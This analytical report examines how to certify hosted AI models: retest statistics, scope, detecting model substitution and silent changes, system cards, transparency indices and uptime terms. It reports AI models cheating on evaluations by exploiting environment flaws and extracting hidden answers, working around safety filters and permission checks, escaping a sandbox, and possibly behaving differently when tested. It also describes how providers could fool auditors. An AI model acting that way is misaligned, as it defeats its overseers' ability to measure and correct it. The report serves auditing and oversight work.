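
Repeating the test does not make the model any safer. If the provider reports only the run with no failures, the certificate will give an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. The calculation assumes that this model had a 5 percent chance of passing, but repeated attempts made the chance far higher.

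If every attempt is logged and counted, a provider can no longer turn a bad record into a clean one by trying again. Suppose the testers record 4, 2, 5, 2 and 0 critical failures in five attempts. The fifth attempt is a perfect result if reported alone, but the full log has 13 failures in 15,000 tests. That is a rate of 0.087 percent, or about 8,700 failures a day at the example provider's volume. The upper bound from all five attempts is about 0.14 percent. Further tests only make the estimate of the true rate more precise.

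A scheme can allow retests without pooling the results if it makes each attempt harder. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 requests. To keep its overall chance of passing at 5 percent, the scheme would have to require about 4,600 clean tests per attempt if it allowed five attempts, and about 5,300 if it allowed ten.

The calculation assumes new prompts each time. If the testers reuse the same 3,000, an unchanged model will tend to fail on the same ones again, so luck matters less. But the provider then knows which prompts the model failed and can tune it to pass them on the retest.

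Retesting after a real repair is legitimate because the earlier failures came from a version that no longer exists. The log should describe the repair, and the testers should use new prompts to check whether it works beyond the cases that exposed the fault. But a provider could change one word in its instructions, claim a new version, and restart the count without repairing anything. Pooling the results of versions that hardly differ would prevent this.

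The scheme's owner should keep the log. If each auditor kept its own, a provider could fail with one and start over with another. Private rehearsals matter less, because an unchanged model that happens to pass one still has only a 5 percent chance of passing an official test with new prompts.

### Narrowing the scope

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor therefore decides what counts as one, and also chooses which tools, data and setting the certificate covers. Zeltser warns buyers that if the scope is vague, such as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what they use.

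A certification that leaves out a small part of a service can miss most of its failures. Suppose a tenth of the example provider's requests involve software tools, and the model fails critically in one in 1,000 of these, compared with one in 100,000 ordinary chats. The service would then have about 1,090 critical failures a day, 1,000 of them in requests with tools. If the certification tested only chat, the model would have a 97 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The certificate would cover 90 percent of the traffic but only 8 percent of the critical failures.

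A list of exclusions on the certificate would show when a provider has narrowed the scope. The scheme could also require the scope to match the product as customers buy it, so that a provider whose product includes tool use by default could not get the model certified without it.

Scope can also shrink after the test, when somebody decides which results count. An example comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that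 described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The three results for the same model on the same tasks differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts also affects the estimate, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to it.

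Safety testers must also decide how to count tests that an agent interferes with. Suppose an agent interferes with 60 of the example provider's 3,000 tests, and the other 2,940 show no critical failures. If the testers discard the 60, the certificate can still report no critical failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate barely changes. If they count each one as a critical failure, the failure rate is 2 percent. The scheme should set the rule before testing starts, and the report should give the number of affected tests whichever rule applies.

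### Serving something other than what was tested

Customers of an online model see only its answers, so they can't tell directly which model produced them. Some resellers exploit this. One reseller in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers had the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

Less drastic changes are common and may be innocent. Providers often quantise a model, storing its weights with less precision, to save computing power. They may also add hidden instructions or change the settings that control how random its answers are. Any of these changes can alter the model's behaviour after certification.

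Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a check that needs only the text of the answers. An auditor sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and compares answers to the same prompt position by position. The more positions at which two answers have the same token, the more alike they are. The distance between the two collections is:

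distance = average matches within the trusted set + average matches within the interface's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If answers match at 12 positions on average within each set but at only nine between the sets, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

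In Gao and colleagues' trials with quantised and watermarked models, the test used ten answers to each of 25 prompts and detected the change in a median of 77.4 percent of attempts. It detected the mildest loss of precision much less often. It could also usually detect a small amount of further training, even when the training was unrelated to the test prompts. This matters for certification because a provider could use further training to weaken a model's refusals without changing the model's name.

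The researchers then checked 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose interfaces all passed; the paper discloses this connection. A difference does not show that the provider intended to deceive anyone, or that the served model is less safe.

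### How far the checks can go

A provider can make model substitution harder to detect by using the substitute for only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this against Model Equality Testing. When a quantised copy of the model supplied 20 percent of a provider's answers, the test flagged it about as often as it would an honest provider.

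A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), is meant for this case. An auditor runs the claimed model and scores how surprising each of the interface's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for a common shift, then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising and compares that count with what honest settings produce.

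When a substitute answered 10 percent of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It wrongly flagged honest interfaces in at most 6.9 percent of simulated audits. Model Equality Testing, adapted to the same conditions, caught none of the substitutions in the comparison. The paper comes from a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, which simulated the substitutions itself by mixing real answers.

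*API-TAIL* did worst at detecting an older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. With typical user settings, it never caught the substitution when the older release handled 10 percent of requests, and it caught only 7 percent of cases when the share was 25 percent. A certificate for a named version means little if the provider can quietly use the previous one for a quarter of its customers' requests.

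*AgentProv* (2026) found that hidden instructions can cause the opposite error, in which text-based tests flag honest providers for substitution. Its alternative test compares which tools a model calls, and it told the two models apart in all 630 pairs in the experiment. After flagging a possible substitution, the method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to identify the substitute and estimate its share of the answers. An auditor could use these results to decide whether to ask about a few misdirected requests or a wholesale replacement.

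All of these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. For a reseller, the reference can be the developer's own interface. A method called *KBF* (2026) used official interfaces as references and caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, with no false alarms in 16 controls. The example provider is harder to check if it keeps its weights secret, because its own interface is the official one. The testers could save a large sample of its answers on the day of the red-team test and compare later answers with that sample. Gao and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to detect changes over time.

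Some chips offer stronger evidence because they can run a model in a protected area and issue a signed record of the software and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3 percent when a small model handled 64 requests at once, though single requests slowed down more. The provider has to cooperate, and customers have to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider's word. A record of the weights alone would not show that the provider had switched off a safety filter running elsewhere.

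### Moonshot's checks on Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can sell access to them. Moonshot wrote in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across vendors and that customers had no easy way to check for this. Its verifier sends a vendor a fixed set of prompts and, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, compares the model's tool calls with a baseline from Moonshot's own service.

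A large discrepancy can have an innocent cause. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a program for serving models, and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The main causes were errors in how the software formatted conversations, and fixing them raised the number to about 1,000. Part of the remaining gap came from a safeguard in Moonshot's service that stops the model from calling tools the customer has not provided. The weights were the same throughout, so checking them alone would not have revealed the errors.

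A later version has six tests, including image reading, long answers and programming. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot plans to publish the vendors' results and gives vendors early access to new models so they can find errors before customers do.

The checks measure whether a vendor's service works like Moonshot's, but they don't test how it handles harmful requests. Moonshot also competes with the vendors it is checking. Because the tool-calling prompts are public, a dishonest vendor could recognise them and send only those to a correctly configured model.

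### Changes between retests

Under AIUC-1's quarterly testing, about 91 days pass between tests. If the example provider changes its model the day after a test, the new version can handle about 910 million requests before anyone tests it. For a change on a random day, the average wait is about 46 days. The gap could be longer if a scheme required only one test in each calendar quarter, since a provider could test on 1 January and not again until 30 June, almost six months later.

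If a scheme retests quarterly, a provider that releases a new version every month would have only four of its 12 versions tested in a year. A retest may also miss a change that makes the model less safe. If a change raises the rate of critical failures to one in 10,000, a suite of 3,000 tests has only a 26 percent chance of finding one. Such a change would remain in use for about ten months on average before a retest detected it.

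Retesting after every significant change would close most of the gap, but only if the provider reports its changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) suggests that many providers don't. It tracked 189 interfaces from ten providers every hour for more than four months, using the probabilities that some interfaces return with each token, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. The paper inferred these changes statistically, and nobody outside the companies has a complete list to check them against.

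Hourly or daily monitoring could trigger a retest within days of a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and costs a thirtieth as much as its alternatives. It looks for prompts where the model is close to switching between different outputs, so that even a tiny change in the model visibly affects its answers. An alarm shows only that something has changed, so the certifier still has to run the safety tests to find out whether the change did any harm.

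### The comparison with Volkswagen

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the same cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. On the technology and law podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the difficulty of protecting AI safety tests from deception as the "Volkswagen problem".

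The comparison fits best if a provider programs its servers to recognise a test. Cai and colleagues analyse a scheme in which software checks incoming prompts against known test questions, sends any matches to the genuine model and sends all other prompts to a cheaper one. They present this as a possible attack and do not report finding a provider that does it. Such a provider could, like the cars, pass every test, even if a competent auditor scored the results honestly.

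It fits less well when the model itself recognises the test. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody designed them to, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. If such a model shows no failures in testing, the upper bound on its failure rate may not hold in ordinary use.

Researchers uncovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. AI auditors can similarly open ordinary customer accounts and send prompts that look like everyday requests. Their job is harder, though, because a grader has to judge whether an answer is harmful, whereas a sensor can measure nitrogen oxides. Auditors also can't keep a hosted model for further tests, as an inspector can keep a car, because it stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can change it at any time.

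## What a transparency report adds

Outsiders can inspect so little that they depend heavily on what a provider publishes about its models. Large AI developers publish four main kinds of document. A system card describes the tests the developer ran on a new model before release. A safety framework is a standing policy on how the company looks for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds them. In a risk report, the company judges how dangerous its models are overall, and in an incident report it explains something that went wrong.

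The documents overlap. Anthropic's 200-plus-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies the company's safety framework, cites its August risk report, and describes an incident in which an external tester saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox.

### Who could check a statement

How useful a transparency report is to a buyer depends on who can check its statements. The Fable 5.1 card includes some statements that a customer can check, some that only an auditor could check, and some that nobody can check as written.

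According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 lets users at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anyone with an account can test this by pasting in a program with a known flaw. One refusal would not disprove the claim, because Anthropic admits that its filters still block some harmless requests, but refusals on 20 ordinary programs would count strongly against it. Readers can also compare one document with another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results.

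An auditor would need access to Anthropic's records to check what the company reports about its own use of Mythos 5.1. The model occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely started helper agents with the checks turned off. Anthropic puts these cases at "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". The model card's summary does not give the number of monitored completions, so there could be nearly 100 cases in a million completions or nearly 10,000 in 100 million. An auditor with the logs could count both the cases and the completions, and could also read a random sample of completions that the monitor had not flagged. If a sample of 30,000 showed no such behaviour, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the monitor missed it in at most about 0.01 percent of unflagged completions.

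Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low rather than very low". The summary gives no probability for either term, so no log or experiment could disprove the rating. Anthropic similarly writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

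The change in rating from "very low" to "low" still shows that Anthropic has become less confident, which the company attributes to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A scheme could make such ratings more useful by requiring providers to specify in advance which findings would change a model's grade, so that an auditor could look for them.

### Four prompts out of 328

A red-team result is much easier to check if the provider publishes exact counts. Kaur made a preliminary review of nine disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one harm rate in all nine came with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures included how strongly the results of related trials were correlated, which readers need to work out the margin of error. Kaur leaves the full audit to a separate paper, so readers cannot yet see how Kaur treated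 borderline cases.

The one exception is presumably the Claude 2 model card of July 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four of the prompts, but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

A reader can still narrow the range for the rate per response. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, each of the four flagged prompts produced between one and five. According to Kaur's account of the card, about half of the responses to one of these prompts were affected, which means two or three. The total would then be between 5 and 18, or 0.3 to 1.1 percent of all responses. If the testers instead flagged prompts by an average score, some of the other 324 prompts may also have produced harmful responses, and the true rate could be higher. Anthropic could have resolved this uncertainty by also publishing the total number of harmful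 responses.

Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 2*, was vaguer. It describes the model as "2x better at giving harmless responses" than its predecessor, which could mean that the failure rate fell from 2 percent to 1 percent or from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent.

### System cards since Claude 2

Later cards are better in some ways. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76 percent, plus or minus 0.29 points, on requests that break the company's usage policy. If the responses were independent, a reader can work back from these figures to the number of trials:

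number of trials = rate × (1 − rate) / (standard error)²

If 0.29 points is a 95 percent margin of error, the standard error is about 0.15 points and the result is based on about 5,600 responses. If 0.29 points is the standard error itself, the result is based on about 1,460 responses. If the report stated the number of responses, readers would not have to calculate it or assume which measure the 0.29 points represents.

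Anthropic's 2026 cards are clearer about which system the company tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards, and Anthropic notes which one it used for each evaluation. These labels are easy to get wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had to change "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

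Some 2026 documents also give useful counts. In its summary of tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports that it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. A reader therefore knows roughly how many trials were run, what counted as a trial, and what graded them.

The list of corrections to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card is better still. Anthropic found three more problems that the model had solved in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. It marked those answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In a second setup with several agents, it found 11 such solutions, blocked the leaks and ran the problems again. The agents solved eight of the 11, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Anyone can check, without access to the model, that losing three problems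 and 0.24 points in each setup fits a test of about 1,250 problems.

The summaries of safety results are less precise. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's summary reports "high harmless response rates", and for Mythos 5.1 it says the model gave undesirable responses to harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. The cards describe these tests in more detail elsewhere, but a buyer who reads only the summary learns how a model compares with other Claude models, not how often it fails. These examples all come from one company, and other developers' 2026 cards may be better or worse.

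### Scores for safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if it does not mention the practice and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard.

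Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice from any framework for each criterion would score 54 percent. The criteria most relevant to certification concern the role of outsiders.

| What the framework commits the company to | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders vet the methods for evaluating a model's capabilities, or contribute to them | 25% | No company scored higher |
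| Outsiders replicate those evaluations | 50% (Anthropic) | OpenAI scored 25% |
| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 25% (OpenAI and G42) | Anthropic scored 10% |
| Outsiders replicate stress tests of the safeguards | 50% (Anthropic) | OpenAI scored 25%, most others 0 to 10% |
| Outside auditors review the company's risk management | 90% (G42) | Anthropic scored 75% |
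| The company will not interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% | All 12 companies scored 0% |

The audit scores are much higher than the rest, but Anthropic limited its promised review to whether it had followed its procedures. An auditor could confirm that without assessing whether the safeguards work. No company scored above 10 percent on setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without such targets in the framework, an auditor has to decide what "sufficient" means.

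Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, so low scores were to be expected in a young industry. They scored only what each company commits to in its framework, and a company may do more or less than that. The choice of documents can change the ranking considerably. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the paper discloses this. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had scored.

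### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of disclosures, from training data to a model's effects on the economy. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Companies could respond to the scores and clarify their practices.

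A company may get no credit for a vague disclosure. One indicator is whether the company lists the five largest sources of data from its own products that it used for training. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic mentions data from users who had opted in, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives a score of 0, presumably because that is not a list of sources.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But companies also became less forthcoming. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74 to 30 percent, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training,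 which it had published a year earlier. Transparency therefore probably did decline, but the size of the decline is uncertain. The 2025 edition also predates the 2026 models, since Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 among those scored.

Most companies published risk evaluations, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot rule out that a model had seen the questions. xAI and Midjourney had the lowest score, 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, neither shares any information about the risks of its models or the steps it takes to reduce them.

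### What the public report should state

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a laboratory would complete for every model and every category of harm. Kaur claims laboratories already have all the data they need. That is doubtful for several fields, such as how often the procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, or how results change when testers reword the prompts. Many laboratories would have to run new experiments to complete these fields.

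A certificate's public report could start with eight fields. The table's middle column gives invented entries for a complete report, and the last column shows what the example certificate states.

| Field | A complete entry | The example certificate |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Model name, release number and default instructions | Blank |
| Safeguards on or off | Input and output filters on, as for ordinary customers | Blank |
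| Trial unit | One conversation of up to ten messages, started afresh | Blank |
| Trials and failures | 3,000 trials; 0 critical failures, 60 one grade lower | 3,000 tests, 0 critical failures; lesser failures blank |
| Repeated attempts | One conversation per prompt; one earlier full run, with 2 critical failures | Blank |
| Grader error | Missed 6 of 100 known harmful answers; flagged 2 of 1,000 harmless ones | Blank |
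| Exclusions | 12 trials discarded after a network fault; no tests with tools or in languages other than English | Blank |
| Date | Tests run 1 to 12 June 2026; report last revised 3 July | Blank |

Seven of the eight fields are blank, and the eighth is only partly filled. The provider's transparency report might supply the missing entries, but the certificate confirms only that the provider has published a report. A buyer would still need to know whether the report describes the same tests and whether the auditor compared it with the test records.

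The missing details can greatly change what the result means. For example, if the 3,000 tests were five answers to each of 600 prompts, the upper bound per prompt would be 0.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Success rates over repeated attempts matter even more when an attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* lists attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7 percent after one attempt and 63.0 percent after 100. A provider has to measure and report both figures because a reader can't calculate the second from the first. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, about 99 percent of attacks would succeed within 100 attempts. Assuming that both figures come from the same set of attacks, some attacks must fail repeatedly while others soon work.

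A transparency report should date its revisions as well as its tests. Anthropic (2025) corrected the figures for one evaluation in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 2 September. It had published the right figures four weeks earlier in the card for a later model, so the two cards gave different results during those weeks.

### Objections to disclosure

Providers have reason to fear that candour will bring bad publicity. After Anthropic released the Claude 4 card, The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* put the worst findings in its headline, although the article concluded that the risks remained low. In VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic's 63 percent appears beside "not published" for the OpenAI models. A hurried reader might well conclude that Claude is easier to attack, although the table has no comparable figure for the others.

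Bad publicity is a stronger argument against voluntary disclosure than against disclosure in a certification scheme. If a scheme requires every certificate holder to complete the same fields, a provider can't look better by leaving one out. Testers who try harder will still find more failures, so the report has to give the number of attempts next to the result. The publicity can also be welcome. The Stack suggested that a cynic might suspect such warnings of having some marketing value. Wan and colleagues found that five large developers all scored near the middle of their index, and suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. A mandatory minimum would suit companies with those incentives, because none of them would have to disclose before the others.

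A detailed report can also help attackers, because failure rates by language and type of harm show them where to concentrate. The eight fields reveal much less than the prompts or the successful attacks would. Knowing that four of 328 prompts worked against Claude 2 does not help anyone find them. If publishing even a category's failure rate would be dangerous, the provider could give the rate to an auditor in confidence and publish it after fixing the weakness. The public report should then mark the field as withheld and give the reason, since readers might otherwise assume that the provider found no weakness.

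A provider can also disclose everything and still be unsafe. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, but the index measures what a company reveals, not how its models behave. A provider could fill in all eight fields accurately and report 300 critical failures in 3,000 trials. A scheme therefore needs to limit failures as well as require providers to publish them, and an auditor has to check that the published figures are accurate.

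Even an unfavourable disclosure can help a buyer reduce a risk. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat application, the safety instructions there improved how the model handled harmful requests. A bank that uses the same model with its own instructions cannot count on that improvement, so the disclosure gives it a reason to test its assistant before customers use it.

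## What uptime and latency commitments show

The example provider also commits to 99.9 percent uptime and a median speed above 50 tokens a second. These commitments are easier to check than a red-team result because servers log the outcome and timing of every request, and nobody has to grade the answers. But they are less strict than they appear, and a provider can meet both while giving customers bad answers.

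### What the percentages allow

OpenAI makes nearly the same promises to some business customers. *Scale Tier for API Customers* describes a plan in which a company pays in advance for a fixed number of tokens a minute from one version of a model, for at least 30 days. In July 2026 the plan came with 99.9 percent uptime and, for GPT-5.5, a speed of "99% > 50 tokens per second", which OpenAI calculates from the median request in each five-minute period. A diagram on the page gives 99.5 percent uptime for customers who pay as they go, so a certificate should state which customers a commitment covers.

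In a 30-day month, 99.9 percent uptime allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. The speed commitment is much looser. Median speed may miss the target in 1 percent of the month's 8,640 five-minute windows, or about 7.2 hours. OpenAI could still meet this commitment if the service were slow for most of one working day, or for 15 minutes every working morning as a bank's staff log on.

A window can pass with up to half of its requests slower than 50 tokens a second, however slow they are. If traffic is even, up to 50.5 percent of a month's requests could miss the target speed without a breach, counting half the requests in passing windows and every request in failing ones. Few services would come near this extreme, but a customer who sends unusually long documents might often be in the slower half, and should ask whether the median covers only its own requests. A second target, for the slowest 5 percent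 of requests, would protect such customers better.

The length of the window matters too. If the service slows down for two minutes, the slow requests make up only about 40 percent of a five-minute window, so the median can still meet the target. With one-minute windows, which some of OpenAI's older contracts use, both minutes would fail.

### How Microsoft and Google count downtime

To interpret an uptime figure, a customer also has to know which failures count, who measures them and what the provider owes if it misses the target. Microsoft (2025) addresses these points in its service level agreement for online services, which covers the AI models it offers through Azure AI Foundry. Google Cloud sets out the terms for its Gemini models in the *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified in June 2026.

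| | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime target | 99.9% | 99.5%, or 95% for some models |
| Downtime this allows in 30 days | 43.2 minutes | 3.6 hours, or 36 hours |
| How failures count | The share of requests that return an error, averaged over every minute of the period | Every minute in which more than 5% of requests return a server error, if this lasts at least five minutes |
| Speed target, for customers with reserved capacity | The average speed meets the target in 99% of minutes | The median speed meets the target in 99% of five-minute windows |
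| Credit for missed uptime | 10% of the fee, or 25% below 99% uptime | 10%, rising to 25% below 99% and 50% below 95% |
| Deadline for claims | 60 days after the incident | 30 days after the customer becomes eligible |

The two companies would score the same failures differently. Suppose 4 percent of requests fail throughout a month, which at the example provider's volume is 400,000 errors a day. Google would record 100 percent uptime, because the error rate never exceeds 5 percent. Microsoft would record 96 percent and owe a 25 percent credit. Google would also not count a total outage of four minutes in every hour, which would add up to 48 hours a month. However, an error rate of 6 percent for one hour counts as 60 minutes of downtime at Google and the equivalent of 3.6 minutes at Microsoft.

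Google's speed measurement starts when the first visible token arrives. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore spend two minutes reasoning, then write its answer at 70 tokens a second and still meet its target of 60. Google sets speed targets for only three models, all from the Gemini 2.5 generation.

Both companies exclude failures outside their reasonable control, and Microsoft gives war, natural disasters and government action as examples. Microsoft also excludes maintenance it announces at least five days ahead. Google excludes requests that use its search engine and errors caused by quotas.

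Google counts only errors with codes in the 500s against its uptime target. This excludes code 429, which a service sends when a customer exceeds a quota or shared capacity runs out. In *429s in Vertex AI for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite in Europe*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer reported that 98 percent of its requests had failed with this code for more than 12 hours. The report is unverified, but under Google's definition, uptime during such a period could still be 100 percent.

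Google also had an outage on 27 February 2026. It lasted one hour and 58 minutes, according to the company's incident report, which the monitoring site Pingoru (2026) reproduces. Customers with reserved capacity received error 503, which counts against uptime, while pay-as-you-go customers mostly received error 429, which doesn't. The distinction probably made no difference to credits. Even if every request had failed for the full 118 minutes, uptime for February would have been 99.7 percent, enough to meet Google's target but not a target of 99.9 percent. Google Cloud's earlier status notice, *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026), gives an end time ten minutes later than the incident report does.

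Google and Microsoft both require the customer to claim the service credit. Google measures errors on its own servers but requires the customer to send log files that show the downtime. Microsoft asks for a detailed description of the incident and then decides in good faith whether it owes anything. Neither company's terms provide for independent measurement.

A service credit is the customer's only remedy. A bank that pays $20,000 a month and gets 99.5 percent uptime would receive a $2,000 credit under Microsoft's terms and nothing under Google's. Microsoft refuses to compensate for lost revenue.

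Public status pages are a poor substitute for a customer's own logs. OpenAI notes on its status page that its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error. If a model that handles 2 percent of traffic fails for a whole day, a combined figure for the month drops by less than 0.07 percentage points.

### Bad answers from a working service

An answer that arrives on time counts as a success under all these terms, however bad it is. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025.

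The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the traffic increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly. About 30 percent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

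The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code the model wrote. The third, caused by a bug in the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips, sometimes made a model discard the most likely next token. Users still received answers, so a dashboard that counts server errors would have shown nothing wrong.

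Anthropic's quality tests missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. It opened an investigation in late August, after users' complaints grew more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the entry on its status page, dates the first fault from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic describes worse answers rather than dangerous ones, and the case is not evidence that the models became less safe. But a fault that weakened a model's refusals could go undetected on the same dashboard just as easily.

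The effects also varied by platform. On Amazon's Bedrock, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 traffic, and on Google's Vertex AI they stayed below 0.0004 percent. At the example provider's volume, 16 percent would be about 67,000 requests in an hour, compared with 750 at Bedrock's peak rate and fewer than two at Vertex AI's. The figures are not strictly comparable, since only the 16 percent figure is for a single hour, but the gap is large. The other two faults did not affect outside platforms. If a certificate named only the model, a customer would not know which of these services it covered, and an auditor who compares a served model with a reference copy would have to do so on each platform.

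A second case, from spring 2026, shows that trying to make a service faster can make its answers worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, describes three changes that affected Claude Code, two of which Anthropic made to reduce delays.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default level of reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it released an update meant to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The update should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human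 reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of software test had all missed the bug.

The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The change in default effort was a trade-off that Anthropic announced in the product and users could undo. It would still have counted as an improvement under a target for total response time. None of the three changes affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models, so a certificate for the API would have stayed accurate while users of Claude Code got worse results from the same models. Rajesh Jethwa, an executive at the software consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the report was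 constructive but had appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

### What a provider needs to keep the promises

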